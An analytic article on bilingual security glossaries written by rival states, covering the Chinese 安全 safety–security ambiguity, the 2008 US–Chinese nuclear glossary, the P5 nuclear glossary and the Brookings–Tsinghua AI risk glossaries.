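# Bilingual glossaries of nuclear, cyber and AI terms written by rival states

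## What these glossaries are and why rival states write them

A bilingual glossary of security terms explains, in two or more languages, what experts or officials from rival states mean by words such as "deterrence", "warhead" or "loss of control". Authors from the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France have written a handful of such glossaries since the 2000s, first on nuclear weapons, later on cyber conflict and, from 2024, on artificial intelligence (AI). Some are little more than word lists, while others give full definitions that every author accepted, but none of them binds a government.

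### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 (anquan) translates both "safety" and "security", which engineers writing in English usually distinguish. Safety is about accidents, such as an injury caused by a stuck valve or a misread dial. Security is about people who intend harm, such as a thief after plutonium or a hacker after a password. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All anquan Is the Same"), follows the critical-systems specialists Bloomfield and Rushby in distinguishing the two by the direction of harm. Safety concerns the harm that a system may do to its surroundings, and security the harm that the surroundings may do to the system.

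Nuclear specialists avoid the problem by using 安保 (anbao), a word with overtones of guarding, for security and keeping 安全 for safety. The P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022), which the five recognised nuclear-weapon states wrote together, has a chapter on both subjects, and its headings correspond as follows.

| Language | Title of chapter 6 | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
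| English | Nuclear Safety and Security | nuclear safety | nuclear security |
| Chinese | 核安全与安保 | 核安全 | 核安保 |
| French | Sûreté et sécurité nucléaires | sûreté nucléaire | sécurité nucléaire |
| Russian | Ядерная и физическая ядерная безопасность | ядерная безопасность | физическая ядерная безопасность |

Russian has the same difficulty as Chinese. It uses one noun, безопасность, for both safety and security, and marks security by adding the adjective "physical". If a drafter omits the adjective, the distinction is lost, as in the glossary's own entry on certifying inspection equipment. In English, Chinese and French, the equipment must meet safety and security requirements, but the Russian version mentions only безопасность. The 2022 edition also defines "nuclear safety" (proper operating conditions, the prevention of accidents and the limiting of their consequences) but has no entry for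 "nuclear security". A reader must infer the meaning of 核安保 (nuclear security) from four narrower entries, including those on the two-person rule and the theft of radioactive material.

Chinese authors did not always use 安保 for "security" in nuclear titles either. The National Academies' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* of 2008, written jointly by US and Chinese scientists, has 核安全 in its Chinese title, the phrase the P5 later used for "nuclear safety". This is partly because "security" has a third sense here. The book deals with deterrence, warheads and arms control, so its "security" is closer to "national security" (国家安全) than to locks and guards. The cataloguing data on the Chinese imprint page nonetheless place it under 核工程-安全技术 (nuclear engineering and safety technology).

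The ambiguity persists in AI. Sheehan and Singer (2025) point out in a note in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that 安全 can cover the extreme risks that "AI safety" suggests to an international audience, but also the cybersecurity of models and the control of politically sensitive content. Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security", and their choices differ. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese think tank's white paper has "Artificial Intelligence Security" in the title. The English text of the *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* by TC260, China's leading AI standards committee, has "safety" in the title and "security" in the first principle. Someone reading only the English could not tell whether the Chinese word had also changed.

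Analysts then draw conclusions from the English. In December 2024 a group of Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on 人工智能安全 and published it in both languages. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) treats the pledge as a case of imagined convergence. It urges caution about the view of Jack Clark, a co-founder of the US developer Anthropic, that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." The same article cites Sheehan, who holds that the loose Chinese term has begun to include international worries about existential risk. The two positions are compatible, because a term this broad can cover a new concern and still cover the old ones. Readers can tell which concerns the drafters of a given document had in mind only from the risks it lists.

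Zhao, who works at Wuhan University, wants to apply the nuclear solution to computing by writing 人工智能安保 for "AI security". His best argument is an example in which the makers of a self-driving car claim that they have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker then gets past the signature check on a software update and changes the threshold at which the car registers an obstacle, so a security failure defeats the safety claim. If the reviewers' paperwork uses 安全问题 for both safety and security problems, they may check the hazard analysis and never ask for a threat model. Zhao concedes that 安全 is fixed in the titles of Chinese laws and standards, and he would leave those titles unchanged. His preprint is one author's proposal, so it is better evidence of the problem than of any change in usage.

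Even in English, writers on AI sometimes use "safety" and "security" interchangeably, as Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) observe in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A Chinese translator who uses 安全 for both words would translate the old and new names identically.

### Why anyone writes them

The practical reason for writing a glossary is that two sides can interpret a term differently even when the translation is sound. US and Chinese scientists still found this with some terms by 2008, after almost twenty years of meetings with interpreters and bilingual members in the room, as the National Academies record in the preface. Their main aim was to agree on what each term means in both languages. Where they could not agree, they wanted each side to at least know how the other uses the term. Precise definitions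 matter both for negotiating treaties and for interpreting another state's military posture, according to Physics Today's *US and Chinese scientists craft nuclear glossary* (2008).

Governments have given similar reasons. In a conference statement reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), the P5 backed an agreed glossary as a way to make their nuclear consultations more efficient. They later presented the finished text as a step towards greater transparency and mutual confidence, which the non-nuclear states had been asking of them. They probably also had a less lofty motive, which was to have a joint result to present without disclosing anything about their warheads.

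### Three formats

A list of equivalents gives only the word in the other language. Most of the 2008 glossary has this form. Entries give the English term, the Chinese characters and their pronunciation, and only selected terms also have a definition with its source, according to the National Academies' *Glossary Organization and Content*. The original plan, still on the National Academies' project page, was to define about 100 of 1,000 terms. "No-first-use of nuclear weapons", for instance, is paired with 不首先使用核武器 with no further text. An interpreter can use the pair to translate the term, but the entry doesn't specify what would count as first use, or whether, for example, a conventional strike on a missile silo would release the other side from its promise.

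An agreed definition is a single definition that all sides accept, published in each language. It is stronger evidence of agreement than a matching term, because the writers had to settle the meaning too. In the P5 glossary, to "de-target" means that missile systems are not aimed at any state's national territory in peacetime, and the five states accepted that wording in four languages. But the definition contains words that also need defining, such as "peacetime", and two states may accept the sentence yet disagree about whether it covers a particular case.

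All ten entries in the P5 chapter on safety and security reproduce definitions from glossaries of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites. On those terms, the five states endorsed existing text. Most of the verification entries have no such source, so they are better evidence of what the five could work out among themselves.

Another weakness of agreed definitions as evidence is that they tend to hide failures to agree. The P5 group worked by consensus, so any one of the five could keep a term out, and readers of the finished glossary can't tell which terms were excluded this way. The 2008 glossary partly addresses this problem by printing several meanings side by side for some terms, and its entry for "limited deterrence" says there is no consensus on the definition.

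In parallel glossaries, each side defines largely the same terms, and neither claims that the definitions agree. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing chose this format for AI. According to the Brookings Institution (2024), they aimed to understand precisely what each other meant. The Chinese team publishes separately, for instance in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The glossaries can include contested terms because neither side has to accept the other's definitions, but readers must compare the definitions themselves. Similar definitions only suggest agreement, because nobody has asked either team to sign the other's text.

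### Official talks, unofficial talks and treaties

Diplomats call talks between governments Track I, and unofficial talks between experts who cannot commit their governments Track II. The P5 glossary belongs to Track I. The other cases belong to Track II: the 2008 nuclear glossary, the AI glossaries, and a glossary of cyber terms by Moscow State University and the EastWest Institute, an American think tank.

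In practice the two tracks are not fully separate. The US Department of Energy funded the American share of the 2008 book, and the Chinese reviewers included a senior researcher from the General Armament Department of the People's Liberation Army. Work can also move from one track to the other. The National Academies state that their project led to the P5 glossary, but they are an interested party, and the five governments' own foreword traces the glossary to a 2011 working group without mentioning the earlier book.

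The P5 are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the five states that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) counts 191 parties to the treaty, including North Korea, whose withdrawal in 2003 remains legally contested. The parties meet at periodic Review Conferences, and each edition of the P5 glossary went to one of these conferences. China sent the first with a formal diplomatic letter, *Note verbale dated 4 May 2015 from the Permanent Mission of China* (Permanent Mission of China to the United Nations, 2015). The P5 (2021) submitted the second as a working paper.

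A paper submitted to a treaty conference does not become part of the treaty, whereas a definitions clause is part of it, and states accept that clause along with the obligations that depend on it. Article IX of the NPT, for example, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India first tested in 1974, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, however its own officials interpret the wording.

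A glossary entry does not bind the states that approve it. The P5 Working Group's foreword says that the glossary has "no legal status", does not change the meaning of terms in any agreement or national law, and does not commit any country to a position in later negotiations. In the AI glossary, the American side adds that official policy will supersede its definitions. A government could therefore approve an entry and then use the word in another sense without breaking a promise. This limits what the glossaries can do, but it may also have made agreement possible, since nobody had to fear that a lawyer would hold an entry against them.

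The difference in status matters for AI thresholds. An AI threshold is a stated level of computing power, capability or behaviour of an AI system at which a state says it will act. Suppose Washington and Beijing promised to notify each other of any "serious AI safety incident". With 人工智能安全 in the Chinese text, the promise could also cover a stolen model or a chatbot that gets round political censorship, which an American drafter may not have had in mind. A glossary could alert both drafters to this difference in meaning before they signed. It is less clear whether its entries could serve as the definition itself, because they were written for conversation and not for enforcement.

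The main cases compare as follows.

| Year | Authors | Languages | Number of terms | Format | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | National Academies and Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control | English, Chinese | About 1,000 | Mostly equivalents; some agreed definitions and some entries with several meanings | None (Track II) |
| 2011, 2014 | EastWest Institute and Moscow State University | English, Russian | 20, then 40 | Agreed definitions | None (Track II) |
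| 2015, 2022 | P5 Working Group, with China as coordinator | Chinese, English, French, Russian | 60 new terms in the 2022 edition | Agreed definitions | None, although governments wrote it (Track I) |
| 2024–2026 | Brookings Institution and Tsinghua CISS | English, Chinese | US text: 26 headings in 2024, nine more terms in 2025, one in 2026 | Parallel glossaries | None (Track II) |

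## The US–Chinese nuclear security glossary of 2008

### Who wrote it and how

The glossary came out of long-running talks between the Committee on International Security and Arms Control of the US National Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control, part of the Chinese People's Association for Peace and Disarmament. In April 2006 the two groups concluded that a joint glossary was feasible. The Chinese group prepared the first list of terms, according to the National Academies, and the two teams revised it by e-mail and at meetings in September 2006 and March 2007. After reviews in both countries, they settled the terms, definitions and references in November 2007. The Atomic Energy Press in Beijing printed 2,000 copies in April 2008.

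Physicists and weapons scientists dominated both teams. Ming-Shih Lu, retired from Brookhaven National Laboratory, chaired the American team of five. Its other members were the physicists Richard Garwin and Alvin Trivelpiece, the geophysicist Raymond Jeanloz, and Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist who studies China. Tian Dongfeng of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons, chaired the Chinese team of ten. Seven of the other nine members came from the same academy or from the Beijing Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics. The choice of terms reflects this membership. Only 50 of the roughly 1,000 terms appear under "Nuclear Strategy" in the index, and most of the others concern warhead design, nuclear tests, reactors, inspections and basic physics.

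The reviewers were a more political group, at least on the American side, where four of the six worked on defence analysis or Asian security. The ten reviewers in China elected Qian Shaojun, the researcher from the army's General Armament Department, to supervise the work, and he led a check of the terms, especially those with definitions. The Chinese definitions therefore had some military scrutiny, although nobody asked the reviewers in either country to endorse the book or showed them the final draft.

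In the preface, the two chairmen sort the terms by the difficulty they caused. For most terms, one side offered a translation and the other readily accepted it, so the entry gives only the equivalent. Where a term had a single meaning in one language but several distinct counterparts in the other, the teams wrote a common definition. Where people use the same words differently even within one language, as soldiers and diplomats sometimes do, the teams printed the different meanings.

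The entry for "nuclear weapon" (核武器) has four meanings. NATO defines a nuclear weapon as the complete explosive assembly. The Russian definition also includes the means of delivery and control. If two states promised to halve their "nuclear weapons", they would count only bombs and warheads under NATO's definition, but also missiles and aircraft under the Russian one.

"Warhead" causes a similar problem. The glossary translates "nuclear warhead" as 核战斗部, the part of the weapon that does the damage, and notes that Chinese writers on arms control often use 核弹头 instead. But the teams also use 弹头 for a missile's re-entry vehicle, which carries the warhead back through the atmosphere. An interpreter who hears 弹头 has to work out from context whether the speaker is counting warheads or re-entry vehicles.

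The teams preferred to borrow definitions, first from international documents, then from official national ones, and then from established reference works. Each defined term has a source number and the mark "From" or "Modified from", so readers can often tell whose wording it is. The English and Chinese texts do not always match, even on physics. Under "fissionable material", the English text gives uranium-236 as an example of a material that is fissionable but not fissile, while the Chinese text gives uranium-238. This is probably a harmless slip, but both teams and two sets of reviewers missed it.

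The strategic entries vary a good deal in how much they explain:

| English term | Chinese equivalent | What the entry contains |
|---|---|---|
| deterrence | 威慑 | One definition |
| compellence | 威逼 | One definition and a note on how it differs from deterrence |
| nuclear deterrence | 核威慑 | One definition and a note on wider uses |
| minimum deterrence | 最低核威慑 | One definition |
| maximum deterrence | 最大核威慑 | One definition, attributed to some Chinese military scholars |
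| limited deterrence | 有限威慑 | A statement that there is no consensus, and three notes |
| active defense | 积极防御 | Three meanings, in separate notes |
| strategic defense | 战略防御 | Two definitions |
| strategic stability | 战略稳定性 | Equivalent only |
| nuclear blackmail | 核讹诈 | Equivalent only |

### Deterrence, 威慑 and compellence

The glossary defines deterrence in English as "the prevention from action by fear of the consequences", and adds that it is a state of mind arising from a credible threat of unacceptable counteraction. The Chinese definition of 威慑 (weishe) follows this closely but is slightly more military in tone. It mentions an opponent (对手), which the English does not, and uses 反击行动, literally "counterattack action", for "counteraction". Economic sanctions would fit "counteraction" more easily than 反击行动.

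The teams cite the same source number for this definition as for the American meaning of "active defense". The Chinese definition of 威慑 is therefore very probably a translation of an American one. It is useful to a Chinese reader who wants to know what Americans mean by "deterrence", but it is weaker evidence of what Chinese officers mean by 威慑.

Some writers on Chinese strategy claim that 威慑 is broader than "deterrence" and also covers compellence. Deterring an opponent means stopping him from doing something, for instance by threatening to bomb his army if it crosses a border, while compelling him means making him act, for instance by bombing until he withdraws an army that has already crossed. The characters of 威慑 allow both meanings, since 威 suggests power and 慑 means to frighten or overawe, and neither indicates whether the frightened party is supposed to refrain from acting or to give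 way.

Suppose a Chinese officer told an American counterpart that a naval exercise was meant as 威慑. The American would hear "deterrence" and take the exercise as a warning against some future step. But the term can be read more broadly, and the officer might also be demanding that the United States withdraw ships it had already sent.

The two teams, including Johnston and the Chinese weapons scientist Hu Side, endorsed the narrower meaning without mentioning the claim. They gave compellence its own Chinese equivalent, 威逼 (weibi), in which 逼 means to force or press. They defined compellence as the threat of force to obtain a desired action from an adversary, and cross-referenced it in the entry for deterrence. They also added a note in both languages explaining that compellence aims to stop an action already under way, while deterrence aims to prevent a future one.

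The note covers fewer cases than the definition it explains. If a state threatens force unless its neighbour hands over an island, it is demanding an action, so the threat is compellence under the definition. But the neighbour is not doing anything the threat could stop, so the note does not cover the case. Even in English, the line between the two concepts is therefore less clear than it appears in the entry.

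The entries show that a group of senior Chinese scientists accepted the distinction and had a word for each half of it, but this does not refute the claim about wider Chinese usage. The teams printed only one meaning under 威慑, although they could have added a second, as they did for "active defense". They may have thought that the wider use was not established, or they may have wanted to encourage the narrower one. Settling this would require passages in which Chinese officers use 威慑 to mean making an opponent do something, which a glossary with borrowed definitions cannot provide.

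Elsewhere in the book, "deter" does not always correspond to 威慑. China's official term for its own policy is "self-defensive nuclear strategy" (自卫防御核战略). The English text says the strategy's basic goal is "deterring" other countries from using or threatening to use nuclear weapons against China, but the Chinese text uses 遏制, to hold back or contain, which is also the glossary's word for the American Cold War policy of containment. An analyst who searched Chinese documents only for 威慑 would miss this statement of what China's nuclear weapons are for.

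The two versions differ more at the end of the same entry. In the English, China maintains "a credible nuclear deterrent force", while in the Chinese it maintains the strategic deterrent role (战略威慑作用) of its nuclear forces. The Chinese text has no counterpart for "credible". That word is important in American deterrence theory, where it concerns whether the opponent believes the threat, so an American reader could draw conclusions from it that the Chinese sentence does not support.

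The entry for "dissuasion" (劝阻) shows how easily a translation can blur the difference between preventing something and stopping it. The English text, which describes American thinking of the time, refers to persuading other powers to refrain from "initiating" a military competition. The Chinese text refers to persuading other great powers to 放弃 ("give up" or "forgo") competition with the United States. If 放弃 is read as "give up", the competition has already begun, and the policy begins to resemble compellence as the teams' note describes it.

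### Limited, minimum and maximum deterrence

The three labels concern how much nuclear force a state needs. The teams treated "limited deterrence" with the most caution, presenting it as a term that only some scholars use. In one usage, it means that the state needs some ability to fight a nuclear war, so that it can inflict losses at every stage of escalation and deny its adversary a victory. The Chinese text specifies a *nuclear* war-fighting capability (核战能力), while the English has only "limited warfighting capability". In another usage, the term refers to France's nuclear deterrent. According to a third note, deterrence can also be non-nuclear.

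A state that practised the first version would need weapons suited to several stages of a war, while one that practised minimum deterrence could manage with far fewer. The English entry defines minimum deterrence as threatening the lowest level of damage that will prevent an attack, with as few nuclear weapons as possible. The Chinese entry defines it as threatening to *use* the smallest number of nuclear weapons (威胁使用最少数量的核武器). The English can easily describe a state with a small arsenal, while the Chinese reads more like a threat of a small strike, which a state with thousands of weapons could also make. Two negotiators, each relying on the entry in their own language, could both endorse "minimum deterrence" with different force levels in mind.

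"Maximum deterrence" is the opposite: a state with great nuclear superiority threatens a massive strike. The teams note that some Chinese military scholars used this term in the past. None of the three entries applies its label to China, so the glossary leaves open whether China practises minimum or limited deterrence. It describes Chinese policy under the official term instead, which includes a promise of no first use and the aim of a "lean and effective" force. This was probably the only treatment that both teams could accept, since a label would have implied a judgement about how many weapons China needed.

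The entry for "nuclear deterrence" reflects a further difference in policy. It defines the term as preventing a nuclear attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. A note adds that, in principle, it could also apply to conventional, chemical or biological attacks, or to non-military assaults on vital national interests. China's declared strategy, as the glossary describes it, rules out using nuclear weapons first under any circumstances, which excludes a nuclear response to a purely conventional attack. "Nuclear deterrence" and 核威慑 are sound translations of each other, but the two governments could still use them to describe different threats.

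### Active defence and strategic defence

The glossary gives three notes on "active defense" (积极防御) instead of a common definition. The first describes China's overall military strategy, which is to take a defensive stance, strike only after the enemy has struck, prepare actively to prevent war and, if war breaks out, use counterattacks and offensive operations to achieve defensive goals. The second gives the American meaning, which is limited offensive action and counterattacks to deny the enemy a contested area or position. The third covers missile defence, where the term means intercepting and destroying missiles or their warheads rather than sheltering from them.

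The Chinese sense of "active defense" applies to a country's conduct of a whole war, while the American sense can apply to the defense of a single hill. An American who knew only the American sense might mistake a Chinese statement about "active defense" for a remark about tactics. The glossary prevents that mistake, but it doesn't define what the first note means by the enemy having "struck". The Chinese phrase is 后发制人, an idiom for gaining the upper hand by moving second. Neither column specifies whether a blockade or a cyberattack would count as the first move, so a state could promise to strike only second and still decide for itself when the first strike had occurred.

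The teams printed two definitions of "strategic defense" (战略防御). The first is a phase of war in which the defender wears down an attacking enemy, preserves its own strength and prepares to go on the offensive. This definition comes from the same source, probably a Chinese one, as the definition of "maximum deterrence". The second is the ability to defeat an enemy's use of strategic military assets, mainly long-range nuclear delivery systems. The term has this second meaning in the name of Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, the plan for a space-based missile shield, which has its own entry in the glossary.

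The Chinese version of the second definition is ambiguous. The phrase 挫伤敌人使用战略军事设施……的能力 can mean either the ability to frustrate the enemy's use of these assets, as in the English, or damage to the enemy's *ability* to use them. The second reading would more readily include destroying missiles on the ground, which many strategists would call a first strike rather than a defence. The context favours the first reading, but a definition in an arms control glossary should not depend on context to settle this.

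The glossary gives only a Chinese equivalent for "strategic stability" (战略稳定性), as it does for "crisis stability" and "arms race stability". By the preface's reasoning, this means that the teams saw little risk of misunderstanding. The risk is probably greater than that, because stability could mean only that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis, or it could also cover the long-term effects of missile defences and larger arsenals. Two governments could endorse "strategic stability" in a joint statement and still disagree about whether a new missile defence system was consistent with it.

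### Reviews, additions and the link to the P5

The teams planned to keep the glossary up to date. They put it online in both countries, promised to show all later changes alongside the original, and intended to review the list about a year after publication. They also planned to discuss how each country used key terms in current policy. According to the National Academies, follow-on work reviewed the glossary's impact and added a small number of terms. Their project summary does not give the results of the reviews, identify the new terms, or show whether negotiators or interpreters misunderstood each other less often.

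Publicity is even weaker evidence of use. *Physics Today*, relaying a report in *Science*, noted that the National Academies had unveiled the book on 20 November 2008, and presented it as the first Chinese–English glossary of its kind. The teams themselves acknowledged that the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Monterey Institute had worked on a dictionary of nuclear terms in 2002. The news item shows that the book attracted notice, and the print run of 2,000 suggests that the publisher expected some readers. An official record of two delegations using the glossary to settle a dispute over a word would be much better evidence.

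The National Academies make the most ambitious claim, that the project led to the P5 glossary of 2015. They and their funder have an interest in the book having mattered, but the claim could still be true. The dates fit, and China and the United States both took part in the later project. Officials in both countries would have had a working example of a nuclear glossary to point to.

"Led to" could mean several things. Work on the 2008 book may have given someone in government the idea, trained people who later worked on the P5 text, or supplied definitions. The five governments do not mention the book in their foreword, which counts against a large influence, though officials often leave unofficial work unacknowledged. Matching definitions would not settle the question, because both groups borrowed from international documents and could have copied the same sentence independently. Drafting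 papers or the recollections of P5 negotiators could establish the link. The National Academies' word alone makes it plausible that the earlier project encouraged the later one, but does not prove that it caused the later one.

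## The P5 nuclear glossary: how it was made, what it covers and how it was received

### The first edition

The P5 glossary grew out of a British proposal to discuss how to verify disarmament. In February 2008 the British defence secretary, Des Browne, offered to host a technical conference on the subject for the five states' nuclear laboratories. By the time the five states met in London in September 2009, the agenda had widened and most of the participants were policy officials. That conference was the first in a series that diplomats call the P5 process.

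*Overcoming disunity* (Hoell and Persbo, 2020) gives the fullest outside account of the glossary. It was written for the European Leadership Network, a think tank whose researchers interviewed more than 60 officials and experts. The study dates the agreement on a glossary to the London conference, but the five states' joint statements, reprinted in the James Martin Center's *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), suggest a later date. In London the five only considered "sharing definitions" of nuclear terms. They approved work on an agreed glossary and set up a working group to write it at a meeting in Paris that ended on 1 July 2011.

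This was a more ambitious aim, since five national lists would have been enough to share definitions. The joint statements do not explain the change.

| Date | Place | Step |
|---|---|---|
| September 2009 | London | The five discuss sharing definitions |
| June–July 2011 | Paris | They approve an agreed glossary and set up the working group |
| June 2012 | Washington | They adopt a work plan for the group, with China in the lead |
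| September 2012, 2013 and 2014 | Beijing | The group meets three times, for two days each |
| May 2015 | New York | China submits the first edition to the NPT Review Conference |
| January 2019 | Beijing | The five decide to start a second phase |
| February, August and December 2019 | Beijing | The group meets three more times |
| February 2020 | London | The group holds its fourth meeting of the second phase |
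| December 2021 | New York | China submits the second edition as working paper NPT/CONF.2020/WP.51 |

The first edition contains 227 terms, according to the P5 Working Group. Three two-day meetings allow about 48 working hours, or less than 13 minutes per term, and each term needed text in four languages. The experts also exchanged drafts or comments between meetings, but they can't have negotiated most of the definitions from scratch. They must have taken many from existing texts, and critics later faulted them for this.

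By their second meeting, in September 2013, the experts were treating the 2015 edition as a "first phase" and setting milestones for it. In February 2015 the five states announced that they would release a first edition for the Review Conference and intended to revise it later. The China Atomic Energy Press printed the glossary in April, and China's Permanent Mission to the United Nations submitted it on 4 May on behalf of all five.

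### The second edition

The five states did little with the glossary for more than three years. At their Washington conference in September 2016, they listed it among the foundations for further work, but the conferences then stopped. France had offered to host the next one but did not do so in 2017. Russia, which would have been next in the old order of hosts, held none in 2018. Hoell and Persbo attribute the gap to worsening relations among the five, although their officials kept meeting at lower levels.

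China took over as coordinator in July 2018 and hosted a conference in Beijing on 30 January 2019, where the five states agreed on the process's first formal work plan. Its five items were a second phase of the glossary, nuclear doctrines, a proposed treaty to ban the production of fissile material for weapons, the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and the treaty that makes Southeast Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone.

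Officials from other P5 states doubted that the group could finish in time. One told Hoell and Persbo that the five could not realistically produce in months what they had said in 2015 would take several years. But at the London conference in February 2020, with the Review Conference due to open in April, the five told civil society representatives that the text was ready, subject to approval in their capitals.

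The pandemic forced the organisers to postpone the conference. The foreword to the P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms (2022 Edition)* (2022) says the text was completed in 2021, at least ten months after the announcement in London. Either some governments were slow to approve the text or officials reopened parts of it, and without a conference nobody had a reason to hurry. China submitted the glossary on 31 December 2021, four days before the conference was then due to open.

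The name "2022 edition" is misleading, because the book does not replace the first edition. The Chinese foreword gives 60 as the total number of entries (共60个词条), while the English foreword's "60 new terms" could mean 60 additions to a longer list. The 2022 edition has no entry for "nuclear weapon" because the 2015 edition already defines it. A reader needs both books, and a footnote in the P5 Working Group's submission to the conference gives the address of the first.

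### Mostly safeguards and reactors

The terms are distributed very unevenly. The 2015 term counts below come from the entry numbers, and the page counts come from the tables of contents.

| Chapter | Terms, 2015 | Pages, 2015 | Pages, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nuclear Arms Control and Disarmament | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| 2. Nuclear Testing and Monitoring | 25 | 17 | 3 |
| 3. Production of Nuclear Material | 28 | 24 | 6 |
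| 4. Nuclear Non-proliferation | 55 | 103 | 14 |
| 5. Nuclear Energy | 27 | 18 | 10 |
| 6. Nuclear Safety and Security | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| 7. Verification, Monitoring and Inspection | (part of chapter 4) | (part of chapter 4) | 12 |
| Appendix | 62 | 32 | 3 |

The six chapters of the 2015 edition contain only 165 terms, so the group's total of 227 must include the appendix. The appendix has sections on disarmament organisations and basic physics, and 33 of its entries are treaty names in four languages. The seventh chapter of the 2022 edition, which the group calls new, has the same title as a section of chapter 4 in the 2015 edition.

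Chapter 4 takes up almost half of the 2015 book. It is mainly about safeguards, the inspections and accounting rules by which the IAEA checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The NPT requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. The five nuclear-weapon states accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer, under a "voluntary offer agreement", which is one of the 55 terms. They therefore devoted the largest part of their joint glossary to rules that apply mostly to other states. This choice is understandable, since the IAEA had already defined much of the vocabulary, but it was unlikely to satisfy states that were waiting for news about warheads.

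The arms control chapter defines "nuclear arms control", "nuclear arms reduction" and "nuclear disarmament". It defines a reduction as a cut in warheads, launchers or delivery vehicles, but the index has no entry for "warhead", a word that had caused difficulties for the American and Chinese scientists in 2008. The "Strategic Policy" section has one entry, "nuclear parity", which means a rough equality between two countries' nuclear forces. The term applies to the United States and Russia, but China insists that its own forces are far from equal to theirs.

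The 2015 index does not contain "deterrence", "no first use" or "strategic stability" in any of the four languages. It also omits "first strike", "escalation", "missile defence" and "negative security assurances", which are promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. The appendix includes four broader political terms: "transparency", "confidence building measures", "reciprocal visit" and "code of conduct".

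In the 2022 edition, "Strategic Policy" has three entries:

- "de-target", for not aiming missiles at any state in peacetime
- "nuclear declaratory policy", for what a state announces in public about its nuclear forces
- "positive security assurances", for promises to help a non-nuclear-weapon state that suffers or faces a nuclear attack.

### The consensus rule

The working group said it proceeded step by step and by consensus. Two of the three strategic entries of 2022 cover subjects on which the five governments had already agreed, which suggests that prior agreement helped a term gain approval. In May 2000 the five had jointly declared that they were not aiming their nuclear weapons at any country. They had also jointly reaffirmed their readiness to help victims of a nuclear attack, most recently in February 2015. The third entry, on declaratory policy, covers any public statement about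 nuclear forces, whatever its content, so no government had a reason to object.

The missing terms are ones on which the five governments disagree. China is the only one of the five with a policy of no first use, and it wants the other four to join a treaty on the subject. It also gives negative security assurances without conditions and wants a treaty on those. Defining a policy doesn't oblige a state to adopt it, so the other four could have accepted an entry for "no first use" without changing their plans. But China could then have used the agreed definition in a draft treaty, and this may have been enough for one of the others to prefer no definition.

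The glossary's most surprising omission is "strategic stability". The five used the phrase in their joint statements of 2009, 2013, 2014 and 2015, including while the working group was active. In 2015 they agreed that further disarmament would have to take into account everything that could affect strategic stability. To agree on a definition, they would have had to decide whether that includes missile defences, which the United States is building and China considers among the threats to strategic stability.

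Some terms may be missing because the experts never reached them, rather than because of a veto. The official who complained about the timetable also mentioned a list of terms that the group would have liked to get through. The group has not published that list or any record of its discussions, so outsiders cannot tell whether, for example, someone objected to an entry on deterrence or nobody drafted one. But the experts did find time over two phases and seven meetings for entries on yellowcake and the maintenance of nuclear power plants, so they at least gave the strategic terms a low priority.

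### A disclaimer of political effect as well

The foreword to both editions denies the glossary any legal status and also rules out any political commitment. The second exclusion goes further because governments in arms control often make promises that are not legally binding but that they still expect each other to keep. The first edition defines a "code of conduct" as typically a political commitment and not a legal obligation, so the glossary commits the states to less than a code of conduct typically would.

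The disclaimer is broad enough to cover even the P5's own use of the terms, because the five also warn that the meanings may differ in other contexts. If, say, a French diplomat used "nuclear disarmament" more narrowly than the glossary does, even at the conference that received it, he would not be contradicting anything France had promised. The Chinese foreword differs a little from the English on commitments, stating that the terms and definitions may not constitute any legal or political constraint (约束) on the five or on other states. This is closer to a general release from obligation than the English wording, which concerns positions in negotiations.

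These reservations make it harder to infer anything from the five states' agreement, because a state gives up very little by accepting a definition on condition that it never has to apply it.

### Why China took the lead

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives the official view in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), the country's national report for the 2026 Review Conference. It says the two editions have contributed to consensus and trust among the five, helped to prevent miscalculation and given the international community a useful reference. It also presents China as having restarted a deadlocked process with the 2019 Beijing conference.

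The ministry gives no example of a miscalculation that the glossary prevented, and one is hard to think of given the glossary's contents. A government might misjudge a crisis because it misunderstood another's use of "deterrence", but it is unlikely to do so because it misunderstood "burnup" or "fuel assembly". The claim about trust is more plausible, because it depends less on which words the experts discussed.

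The ministry's remarks on transparency suggest a second motive. China holds that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and gradual, that disclosing sensitive information can do harm, and that its no-first-use pledge is the most practical form of transparency. Western governments want figures, and the United States complained in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review about the lack of transparency on the scope and scale of China's modernisation. Western officials also asked Hoell and Persbo's team why China alone had announced no moratorium on making fissile material for weapons. All five states could benefit from a joint result that disclosed nothing about their warheads, but China probably needed one most because these questions remained open.

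Hoell and Persbo attribute the second phase to China's determination to produce a long document that would showcase the progress made since 2015. They do not name a source for this, and the resulting document had only 60 terms, about a quarter of the first edition's total. If China did want a long text, the other states may not have agreed, or time may have run out.

The division of labour among the five may explain as much as any of these motives. France led the work on a common format for national reports, and Britain hosted expert meetings on verification and nuclear testing. China needed a project too, and its weapons scientists had recently produced the 2008 glossary with their American colleagues. A glossary was also one of the least awkward subjects available to Beijing. Work on fissile material, which France later took on, would have raised the question about the moratorium at every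 meeting.

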